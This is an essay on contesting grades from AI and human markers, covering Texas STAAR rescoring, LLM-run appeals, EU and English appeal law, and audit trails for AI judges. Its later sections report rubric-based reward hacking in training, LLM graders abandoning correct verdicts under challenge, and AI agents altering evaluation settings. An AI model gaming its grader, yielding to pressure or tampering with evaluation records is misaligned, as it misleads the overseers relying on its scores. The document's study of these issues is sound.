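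Human scorers also grade at least a quarter of answers, plus any that the engine flags or scores with low confidence. When a person grades an answer, the human score counts instead of the engine's.

If a parent or school district doubts a score, district staff can request a rescore, which a person always does. Requests have risen steeply, according to Menchaca's *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026). The 2025 figures for raised scores come from The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), published while the state was still reviewing requests.

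| Spring | Requests to rescore reading answers | Scores raised | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | No figure | |
| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 | About 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | Over 13,300 | About 21% |

Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, says requests increased because superintendents heard from one another and in the news that they could make them. A smaller share of requests succeeded as the number grew, perhaps because districts became less selective.

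These success rates are weaker evidence about the engine's accuracy than they appear, because the state never lowers a score on review. Suppose two competent markers disagree on 40% of essays, and the second is as likely to go higher as lower. Rescoring would then raise the scores of 20% of essays and lower none, which is close to the 2026 result, even if nothing was wrong with the original scoring. The agency made a similar point when it wrote to a superintendent that the changes reflect the variability of judging writing. The rates also cover only the answers that districts chose to send.

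Ordinary disagreement can't easily explain every score change, though. Dallas sent in roughly 450 third-grade tests in 2025, and 85% came back with higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Across the state, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted.

The 2026 corrections also don't show that people score better than the engine. The engine had given 58% of the 13,300 scores that were raised, and people had given 42%. The engine scores roughly three quarters of answers, so human scores were over-represented among the corrections. But people score the difficult answers, those in which the engine has low confidence. Texas Education Agency's *Automated Scoring Methods and Results*, the state's study of the spring 2024 tests, found that the engine did poorly on these. Nobody can work out which kind of score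 was more often wrong without knowing how many requests concerned each.

Corrections changed the scores of under 0.5% of written answers on the spring 2026 reading tests, which more than 3.2 million students took. That share isn't an error rate, because most of the other answers were not rescored on request. A correction can still matter a great deal to a student. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 resubmitted tests came back with higher scores. Seven students went from failing to passing English, and some of them avoided a remedial class.

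### When the court has only two numbers

A group of Texas districts also went to court, suing the state's education commissioner in 2024 partly on the grounds that computer scoring had made the test invalid. They lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wasn't persuaded by the many scores that had gone up on review. He reasoned that a rescore shows whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right.

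Brister's objection applies to any dispute between two holistic scores. If the engine gives an essay 4 and a person gives it 6, a third party has no claim about the essay to examine. Itemized verdicts might have given the districts better evidence, such as a verdict that an essay has no central claim when its second sentence states one. Such verdicts would have helped much less with disputes over how well a student develops an idea.

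### The 27,200 students in September

A month before Menchaca reported the rescoring requests, the state announced separate corrections that had given about 27,200 students extra credit on the same spring's reading tests. Menchaca (2026) explains in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that the state's content experts had reviewed "text entry" questions, in which students type a number, word or short phrase. The engine had graded none of the changed answers, and no family had to ask for the review.

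The experts reviewed more than 1.6 million exams and raised the scores on about 1.7% of them. Some schools' ratings rose as a result. Central Middle School in Galveston, for example, went from a D to a score of 75. The state's check helped about twice as many students as the 64,489 requests did, and it reached children whose parents and schools hadn't noticed a problem. Short answers are easier to recheck than essays, so the same effort might not yield a similar result for essays.

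### What Texas families can see

Texas parents can look up test results in an online portal. For spring tests, it shows each question, the correct answer with a rationale, and the child's answer (Texas Education Agency, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). The portal now also shows a model essay that would earn the full 10 points (Texas Education Agency, *Accessing Student Test Results*, 2025). *TexasAssessment.Gov Features for Parents to Review STAAR Results*, a notice to families from the Texas school district PISD, also lists the writing prompts and the student's own essays among the items parents can see.

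This is a good deal of access to the work, but none of these descriptions mentions a reason for the child's score. A parent can compare an essay that got 4 with one that deserved 10 and guess at what was missing, but has no criterion-level verdict to dispute.

A rescore adds little explanation of the grade. For essays the state rescores automatically, the Texas Education Agency's *Additional STAAR Reports* describes a form that gives the district the old and new scores, each with a label such as "Limited" for 4 or "Partially Developed" for 6. The form has no field for what the second marker judged differently.

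The state began these automatic rescores with the December 2025 high school tests. A person now rescores the essay of any student who is one point below the next performance level, without anyone having to request it (Texas Education Agency, *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*). A 2025 law requires similar rescoring from the 2027–28 school year, when a new test replaces STAAR (Texas Education Agency, *Overview of House Bill 8*, 2025).

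### Appeals that a language model decides

A Turkish university has tried a form of appeal that requires much less human work. Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul (2025), in *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education*, describe AI-PAT, a tool in which language models both grade exams and answer the appeals. They used it in autumn 2024 on a programming course with 102 registered students.

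A model graded each answer against a rubric. One question asked what was wrong with a line of C++ code that copies an object. Its rubric, which a language model had written, gave 3 points for identifying the fault, 3 for explaining that the code would call itself endlessly, and 2 for the correct syntax. A student who disagreed with a grade submitted an objection through an online form. The model then received the question, the rubric, the student's answer, the first evaluation and the objection, and wrote a reply.

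Students filed 185 appeals across about 850 papers, and 137 of the appeals (74%) changed the grade. The average appealed grade rose from 21.6 to 34.4 out of 100, an average gain of about 17 points for each grade that changed. Students' complaints included getting no credit for partly correct answers and losing marks for small syntax errors.

A 74% success rate for appeals could mean that the first grades were bad, that students chose their appeals well, or that the model changed grades too readily. Aytutuldu and colleagues don't report any expert check of the revised grades, so their figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Even a human check might not have settled every case. When two human graders marked the same 30 answers to one exam question, their averages differed by about 2 points out of 15.

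Although students had the right to appeal, 43 of the 49 who answered a survey at the end of the course opposed using the tool again. None expressed confidence in its fairness or thought it better than human grading, but nearly half said its feedback had helped them learn.

An earlier experiment shows that AI graders can give in when challenged. In *My Grade is Wrong!* (Hong, Cai and colleagues, 2024), language models graded 500 essays on four aspects of critical thinking, such as the use of evidence. ChatGPT, playing the student, then argued against every grade, right or wrong. GPT-4o kept its correct grades only 29% to 62% of the time and corrected its wrong grades 14% to 42% of the time, depending on the aspect. The challenge made its grading less accurate on all four aspects.

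The researchers' alternative, called CAELF, makes the models argue before they concede:

1. Two "teaching assistant" models, one inclined to praise and one to criticize, discuss the essay and the student's objection.
2. A "teacher" model lists their arguments and identifies which ones attack which.
3. A program selects the largest set of arguments that don't conflict and that can answer every attack on them.
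4. The teacher model bases the grade on that set.

When challenged, CAELF kept 76% to 92% of its correct grades and corrected 23% to 58% of its wrong ones, even though it ran on a smaller model than GPT-4o. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. For essays' conclusions, GPT-4o's two rates imply that 28% of grades were right after the challenge, but the paper reports 40%. The gap between the two systems is large enough that this probably doesn't change which one did better. The test also used an opponent instructed to disagree every time, and real students would be right more often.

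These models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, gave up many correct verdicts when Brown and colleagues showed it a false expert note. A model that reviews appeals should therefore have to cite the passage that changes the verdict, and a person should check a sample of the verdicts it changes and of those it keeps.

### Reviews and appeals in England

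In England, a school can ask the exam board to review a student's marking in GCSEs and A-levels, the main school exams. Under the rules of the exam regulator, Ofqual, the reviewer may change a mark only if no marker could reasonably have given it under the mark scheme. A reviewer who would only have been a little more generous must leave the mark unchanged. Marks can go down as well as up. If the school still disagrees, it can appeal to the exam board and then ask Ofqual to examine whether the board followed its procedures.

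An itemized report would help an appeal meet this standard on some criteria. For example, if a criterion requires the answer to name another painkiller and the answer recommends paracetamol, no reasonable marker could fail it on that criterion. An appeal over whether an argument is "well developed" would usually fail, whether or not the report quotes the answer.

Ofqual doesn't allow AI to be the only marker, so a student who challenges one of these grades shouldn't be challenging a decision made by AI alone. This safeguard is only as good as the human marking, for the reasons Williamson's working paper gives.

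University students in England and Wales can take an unresolved complaint to an independent body, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. The Higher Education Act 2004 excludes complaints about academic judgment, so the adjudicator won't decide whether an essay deserved a 58 or a 62, but it can consider whether the university followed its own marking rules or treated the student fairly.

AI judges make that boundary harder to draw. If a judge supports a verdict with a sentence that isn't in the essay, the error looks factual or procedural, so the adjudicator could consider it. If no academic made the judgment, a student could argue that there was no academic judgment to exclude. Itemized reports would help students make both arguments because they show what the judge cited, though it may have relied on something else.

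Students in the United States have fewer legal means of contesting a grade. The federal law on education records, FERPA, lets parents and adult students inspect records and ask for corrections. They can use it to correct a wrongly recorded grade, but not to dispute whether the work deserved the grade.

### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

In a 2017 case brought by Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, the EU's Court of Justice held that exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. Candidates can therefore ask for a copy under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An AI judge's stored verdicts on a named student's essay would presumably count as personal data too.

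Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

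The Court of Justice explained that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated them a poor credit risk. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If a company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

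The case was about credit, but an itemized report comes close to the kind of explanation it describes. A student can see which criteria the essay lost points on and work out what the score would have been without those deductions. But the report may not reflect the criteria the judge "actually applied." If the judge marked an essay down partly because of who seemed to have written it, then cited a weak conclusion, the student has received a plausible reason instead of the real one.

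Article 22 also has a large gap. It doesn't apply if a teacher genuinely reviews the AI's grade, because the decision is then not fully automated. Approving every grade unread probably doesn't count as review. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself when the lender relied heavily on it. An AI's grade could be treated the same way if university staff nearly always accept it.

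The EU's AI Act would fill part of the gap, because its right to an explanation doesn't depend on full automation. The Act lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes among its high-risk uses. Article 86 applies when an institution bases a decision on such a system's output, and the decision significantly affects someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A failed final exam would be much more likely to qualify than a low mark for homework. The person affected can ask the institution for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't entitle them to a new grade.

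The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as grading. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a lawyer could argue that it took effect on the original date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so students would be unwise to count on Article 86 before December 2027.

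### Students appeal only the harsh mistakes

The pharmacy student's appeal against verdict 4 would succeed but make the grade less accurate, raising the score from 8 to 9 when the correct score is 4. The student has no reason to mention the false passes in verdicts 2 and 3.

The same thing happens across a class. In the earlier stratified example, 70 false passes and 60 false fails among 1,000 verdicts nearly canceled out. Suppose students successfully appeal 40 of the false fails. This helps those students and cuts the number of wrong verdicts from 130 to 90. But the share of criteria marked as met rises from 70% to 74%, further from the true 69%, which inflates the class average.

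Texas never lowers a score on appeal, so appeals can only push scores up. England lets marks fall, which reduces this upward drift but makes students hesitate to contest real mistakes. A school could instead limit an appeal to the disputed verdicts and use random spot-checks to estimate how many false passes remain, which appeals and other targeted checks can't do.

### Who can afford to object

Texas charges $50 for a rescore that doesn't improve the score. The Texas Education Agency's current instructions for districts, *Reporting Events*, require staff to include a purchase order number with each request. If every unsuccessful request in 2026 cost $50, districts paid about $2.6 million, an average of about $40 per request, including successful ones.

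Dallas paid for its students. The principal of the high school where seven students moved up to a pass told The Dallas Morning News that few of its mostly low-income families would have risked $50 themselves. A student with the same essay in a district that doesn't submit requests may never get the second reading. This difference also affects schools, because the state rates them partly on these scores. The Austin Chronicle reports that 38 campuses in Arlington received higher scores after the district sent its tests back, and some rose by a whole letter grade.

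Itemized reports make mistakes easier to find, but they help some parents more than others. A parent who understands rubrics and has a free evening will get more out of 35 verdicts than one who doesn't. Automatic rescoring near a pass mark doesn't depend on a parent's skill or free time, which is a strong argument for it.

### Appeals that dispute everything

A student can now paste an itemized report into a chatbot and ask for an objection to every lost point. If the report has 12 "not met" verdicts, the chatbot can dispute each one separately, whereas a holistic score contains few specific judgments to dispute.

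Suppose an AI judge marks 300 criteria as not met across a class, and 30 of those verdicts are wrong. Of the verdicts that students dispute, the reviewer overturns 80% of the wrong ones and is persuaded to overturn 10% of the correct ones.

| What students dispute | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 25 wrong verdicts and 25 right ones | 20 | 2 or 3 |
| All 300 | 24 | 27 |

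Disputing everything corrects four more mistakes but creates about 24 new ones, and it takes six times as many decisions. The risk of new mistakes is greater if the reviewer is a language model. In the CAELF experiment, the simulated student was in effect a chatbot that appealed every grade, and its appeals led GPT-4o to change many correct ones.

Charging a fee or limiting the number of appeals would reduce the volume but also deter students with good cases. A better filter is to hold appeals to the same rule as the judge. Each objection should name one verdict and point to the passage that refutes it, and a program can confirm that the passage exists before anyone reads the argument. "Verdict 4 is wrong; the last sentence recommends paracetamol" would pass this check. An irrelevant quotation would pass too, but a reviewer can reject it in seconds. Some fair objections, such as that the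 judge misread the criterion, have no single passage to cite, so the form needs another route for them.

### When the graded party is an AI model

An AI model can't appeal an unfair grade, and in most tests nobody asks it whether the grade was right, so objections come from people with an interest in the result. Most documented disputes have been about answer keys, grading programs or public votes rather than the verdicts of AI judges, but whether an objection succeeds depends on the same conditions.

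A model's developer has the most obvious reason to look for correct answers that the grader wrongly failed. Anthropic's guide to evaluations reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks AI agents to reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After these problems were corrected and the model was allowed to work with fewer restrictions, it scored 95%. The researcher could find the errors because the individual failures were open to inspection. Developers have little reason to search as hard for answers that the grader wrongly passed.

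Outside researchers can challenge errors that raise a grade as well as errors that lower it. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI for science, examined the exam's chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers. The exam's creators had experts review a set of questions in those fields and health, and put the figure at about 18%. The two sides still disagreed, but other chemists and biologists could look up the particular answers in dispute.

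Rivals and the public also have reason to question high grades, which students almost never appeal. In April 2025 Meta announced a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers. Critics noticed that the ranked version was tuned for conversation and was not the one Meta had released. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its policies and added the released version, which ranked far lower. Readers could see that voters had liked long, enthusiastic answers, but they couldn't show that any one vote was mistaken, because each vote recorded only an overall preference and no reason for it.

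A successful challenge to a benchmark also affects more grades than a student's appeal. After correcting one answer or criterion, the maintainers have to regrade every model that has taken the test, and scores in older papers stay uncorrected. Giving challengers access to the questions and rubrics is also harder, because if the maintainers publish them for outsiders to check, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and later scores will mean less. If the maintainers keep them secret, they are left to judge complaints about their own work.

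Patients are the least able to contest an AI grade. Suppose an AI judge credits a medical chatbot with warning that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys when it gave no such warning. The developer benefits from the mistake, and a rival may never see the transcripts. Patients who take ibuprofen on the chatbot's advice have no grade of their own to appeal and usually can't find out that the verdict exists.

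## Itemized verdicts as an audit trail for overseeing AI systems

Patients can't check how the chatbots they use were graded, so someone else must be able to, perhaps months later and without the developer's help. That person needs an audit trail, a stored record from which a third party can reconstruct and re-examine a grading decision. An itemized report provides part of this record, but it leaves out what the judge received and what people did with its verdicts.

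### What the record must hold

This invented record covers verdict 2 of the ibuprofen report, in which the judge credited a kidney warning that the answer never gave.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Graded work | The patient's question and the full answer, with its four sentences numbered |
| Rubric | Version 3, criterion 2: "Warns of kidney harm", 3 points |
| Judge | Name and exact version of the model, its vendor, and the date and time of the request |
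| Prompt | The complete text sent to the judge |
| Settings | Temperature 0 (least random), 500-token limit, one criterion per request |
| Raw output | "Met. The answer warns: 'Taking the two together can also damage your kidneys.'" |
| Cited evidence | The quoted sentence, which the judge places in sentence 3 |
| Failed check | Existence check: no match in any of the four sentences; sent to a reviewer |
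| Human override | Changed to "not met" by reviewer 14, a pharmacist, who had seen the judge's verdict |
| Reason for override | "I read the whole answer. It never mentions the kidneys." |
| Effect on score | From 8 to 5 out of 10 |

With this record, an auditor can settle verdict 2 by reading four sentences. The other fields help the auditor work out how the error happened and whether it affected other answers. For example, the complete prompt would show any author's name or source label that might have swayed the judge. If the judge graded a transcription, or saw only some of a project's files, the record needs to include exactly what the judge saw as well as the originals.

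*LLJ Cards* (2026) provides templates for users of AI judges to document the model's version, access date, sampling settings, final prompt and scoring method. These details describe the judge in general, but an audit of one grade also needs the judge's raw output, because software often changes it before it becomes a score.

*SaaSBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on building business software, has a judge return a score and a brief explanation. A program caps the score at the maximum. If the judge is unavailable or its reply is unreadable, the program drops the item from both the points earned and the points available. A failed request on the kidney criterion would therefore raise the ibuprofen answer's score from the correct 4 out of 10 (40%) to 4 out of 7 (57%). An auditor who sees only the percentage can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better answer or a failed request.

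A record of failures also helps people find the right cause. *Agreement Without Alignment* replaced one of its planned judges, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because the model's replies failed a format check. The paper later traced the failures to the batch service that carried the requests, which hadn't enforced the required format. A note that read only "unsuitable judge" would have hidden the cause.

Human changes to scores also need explanations. On one of the four college chemistry questions that Rao and Callison-Burch used, the criterion-level verdicts explain only 54% of the variation in teaching assistants' total scores. The assistants gave 13 students full marks there while marking every criterion as not met, because they had graded those answers as a whole. They manually adjusted the scores of another 51 of the 298 answers by 1 or 2 points. The data include the size of each adjustment but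 not the reason for it.

### Replaying a decision and re-judging it

Replaying a decision means running the same judge on the same inputs with the same settings to check whether the recorded process produces the recorded verdict. Re-judging means having a person or a model grade the stored work afresh to check whether the verdict is right. If a replay reproduced verdict 2, it would confirm that the judge invents the kidney warning, but the verdict would still be wrong. Re-judging would correct the verdict without explaining how the judge reached it.

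Replay is often impossible with a hosted model because it runs on the vendor's servers, and the school or developer using it has no copy. The vendor may withdraw the model, or change it under the same name so that the stored prompt goes to a different judge. The auditor can then only re-judge, and a different verdict may reflect the new judge instead of a mistake by the old one. Sunkavalli's essay audit found that a new version can be much harsher.

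A judge with downloadable weights avoids this problem if someone stores the weights and the software that ran them. An auditor can still replay the steps that follow any judge's reply, such as the existence check and the arithmetic.

The same model may give different verdicts when it is rerun on the same material. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash decide the same 819 criteria on students' chemistry answers in three runs, each with five worked examples per criterion. Its accuracy was 80.0%, 80.7% and 81.0%. At least eight verdicts must have changed between the least and most accurate runs, and many more could have changed in directions that offset each other. A single rerun that doesn't match the recorded verdicts therefore does not prove that someone tampered with the record.

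A successful replay can also be misleading. Rao and Callison-Burch's software, Autorubric, can save a judge's replies and return the saved one when it receives an identical request. This cuts costs, but an auditor should turn this feature off because a saved reply adds no evidence.

With item-by-item records, reviewers can find out why two runs differ. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe a shared format and public collection for AI evaluation results. They reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared each item's score with the official one. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of scores matched, which fits ordinary randomness in the models' answers. On a reasoning test, the official records for one model contained only empty answers, each scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On a third benchmark, the two runs used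 different test items because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. These were benchmark scores, not AI judges' verdicts, but similar faults could affect a judge.

### What grading tools and benchmarks keep

Autorubric records each verdict and the reason for it. When several judges vote, it keeps every judge's reason so that reviewers can see why the judges disagreed. Its "cannot assess" verdict, meant for cases such as a missing attachment or garbled text, keeps a technical problem from being mistaken for a fault in the work.

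The effect of a "cannot assess" verdict on the score depends on a setting. Suppose a judge gives this verdict on the kidney criterion and grades the rest of the ibuprofen answer correctly. Autorubric skips the criterion by default, which gives a score of 57%. Counting the criterion as zero gives 40%, and giving it half credit gives 55%. An auditor can't reproduce the score without knowing which setting the grader used.

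Autorubric records less about the setup. It saves the random seed and some of the configuration, but Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that this doesn't cover every prompt, model and option. Exact reconstruction also requires the original code and inputs. Their own paper illustrates the problem, because it describes version 1.5.3 of the software but reports experiments from earlier versions with different prompts and defaults. They disclose this, so readers know not to expect the current version to reproduce the results.

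Published evaluations often omit far more. By May 2026, the collection that Batzner and colleagues describe held over 200,000 results in 31 formats. Averaged across the formats, only 23% of results gave the temperature and 27% gave the platform that ran the model. Missing details can matter a lot. For example, LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same benchmark because the testers used different evaluation software. The collection accepts files with the prompt, output and score for each item, but doesn't require them.

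Peng and colleagues published all of the RuVerBench benchmark, including the AI systems' outputs, the criteria and the human labels. Anyone can therefore dispute a label or test a new judge without repeating the roughly 500 hours of labelling. They left out about 6% of the original criteria as unclear, including some that demanded the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date or source. Web pages also change, so if a verdict depends on one, the record should include a copy from when the verdict was made.

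Benchmarks of professional work are often less open. *JudgmentBench* (2026) publishes its attorneys' rubric scores and comparisons, but notes that many similar legal benchmarks from industry, including those of Harvey and Thomson Reuters, are not fully public. Developers who keep test items secret so that models aren't trained on them could still show the graded items to an outside auditor in confidence.

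### Grades as training rewards

Developers also use rubric grades to train models. The model writes answers, an AI judge grades them on each criterion, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge regularly passes answers that don't meet a criterion, the model can learn to produce such answers. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

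Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used criterion-level verdicts to measure this. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, three leading models regraded its answers to 300 test questions in each subject. The researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit:

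exploitation rate = points for new credits that all three models reject ÷ points for all new credits

If the new credits are worth 20 points and the three models all reject 13 points' worth, the rate is 65%.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

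Total scores couldn't have supported this analysis, because they don't reveal which credits are new.

The judges' explanations helped locate the faults. GPT-5.4 read the criterion and both sides' explanations for each of 53,447 wrong credits and described what had gone wrong. In 36% of cases, the training judge had given credit for meeting only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it had credited something the answer never stated or left unsupported, and in 29%, it had matched the criterion too loosely. Verdict 3, which treats advice to be careful as advice to ask a pharmacist, would belong in the last group. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting up criteria that contain several requirements would therefore be sensible with either judge.

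Regular records also show when training stops helping. On HealthBench, the model trained on medical questions with the weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while its training scores kept rising. Correcting the stored grades doesn't undo what the model has already learned, but a developer who has saved earlier versions of the model can go back to one from before the decline.

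The three regrading models make mistakes too, so their verdicts are only a better estimate. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which regrades answers with a stronger judge every 20 steps, explains why the comparison is still useful. A constant bias in either judge shifts all its scores by the same amount, so it can't widen the gap between the two judges during training.

Regrading works best on the original answers. In a training experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. To check this gain, they had a different judge grade new answers that the model wrote before and after training. The gain was only 0.023, which could be chance. Because both the answers and the judge had changed, the check can't show whether the first judge was too generous. Regrading the stored answers would have changed only the judge.

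Some training setups never collect evidence that would be useful in an audit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tells its training judge to return only true or false for each criterion, without explanations. The log can show which criteria the judge credited, but not how it interpreted them.

An auditor can sometimes date the start of reward hacking without separate verdicts on each criterion. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased the rewards, for example by adding a bonus for self-praise, so that they could tell roughly when each model began to exploit the bias. They then gave an AI agent the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics from each training step. The best version of the agent estimated the start with an average error of 20 steps across six training runs. Simpler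 monitors that read one step at a time missed three of the six. Separate verdicts would still make it much easier to trace the problem to a misapplied criterion.

### Logging and oversight duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act will require some record-keeping and human oversight when its high-risk rules start to apply to graders in December 2027.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
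|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, such as a company that sells a grading tool | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 14 | The provider | Design it so that people can oversee it and override its output |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, such as a university that uses the tool | Assign human overseers, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell students about the AI |

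These duties cover AI that evaluates students' learning. They generally don't cover a judge that a developer uses to test a chatbot, because the judge isn't evaluating a person. An AI judge that graded the ibuprofen answer would be covered if a pharmacy student had written the answer for an exam, but usually not if a chatbot had. The Act may also exempt a tool that only checks a teacher's finished marks for inconsistencies.

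A university can take on a provider's duties without building a model. Under Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, anyone who changes an AI system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. A university that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to grade exams could therefore have to meet the duties of both provider and deployer.

The law requires much less than the record for verdict 2 contains. *Article 12* requires logs to help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. It doesn't specifically require a grader to log separate verdicts, quotations or reasons.

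The retention rule also has gaps. A university that uses a vendor's hosted tool may control few of the logs. Logs must be kept for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose, but a university that kept them for only six months could delete the logs from a June exam in December while an appeal was still open.

Human oversight is harder to document than the judge's output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't show how people exercised that oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise argues that an organizational chart is not enough, and recommends recording who reviews the system, what they may decide, what prompts them to intervene and what happened when the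 system behaved abnormally. For a grader, recording approval times would also help, because a log showing that a reviewer approved 35 verdicts in 20 seconds is good evidence that nobody checked them.

### Wrong, missing and altered records

A complete log can still contain many wrong verdicts. One chemistry criterion in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests gave a point for partly explaining how potential energy relates to ionization energy. Gemini matched the teaching assistants on only 5 of 32 answers, mostly because it awarded the point when they hadn't. This probably happened because a separate criterion covered full explanations, and the assistants gave credit for only one of the two. A student who explained the relationship fully had also explained it partly, and a judge that saw one criterion at a time couldn't know that only one should earn credit. The log included a reason for every verdict,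 but the fault became clear only when the verdicts were compared with the assistants' grades.

Accurate verdicts can also miss a decline in quality that the rubric doesn't cover. Even when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the stronger judge, AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more of the required points but was less accurate and less concise.

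Developers decide what to log and release, so a company could run several judges and keep only the records from the most favourable one. Numbering every run would make missing ones easier to spot. Fixing the plan in advance also helps. *Agreement Without Alignment* did this by sealing its final list of materials before extracting the human labels for the test. Who did the grading also matters, so Batzner and colleagues' format records whether the model's developer or an independent party ran the evaluation.

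Privacy can conflict with keeping a full record. An essay may describe a student's illness or family, and patients' questions to a chatbot can be just as revealing. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention periods therefore do not apply where data protection law requires otherwise. Replacing names with codes helps, although the text may still identify its writer. Deleting the work and keeping only the verdicts protects privacy better, but leaves an auditor with nothing to check the verdicts against. A school could keep full records until the last date for appeals, and after that keep only counts of the errors it found.

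The system under evaluation must also not be able to change the record. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, AI agents ran commands on the company's research computers and changed evaluation settings. Logs therefore belong on a separate system that the graded model can't write to. Hong and colleagues use a hash to lock a rubric. A hash can also reveal later changes to a record, but it must be stored where the model can't change it, or the model could alter the record and compute a new hash.

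People's corrections shouldn't erase anything either. In Batzner and colleagues' collection, accepted records never change, and contributors fix errors by adding a correction or retraction. By the same rule, the judge's "met" for verdict 2 should stay in the record beside the pharmacist's "not met".
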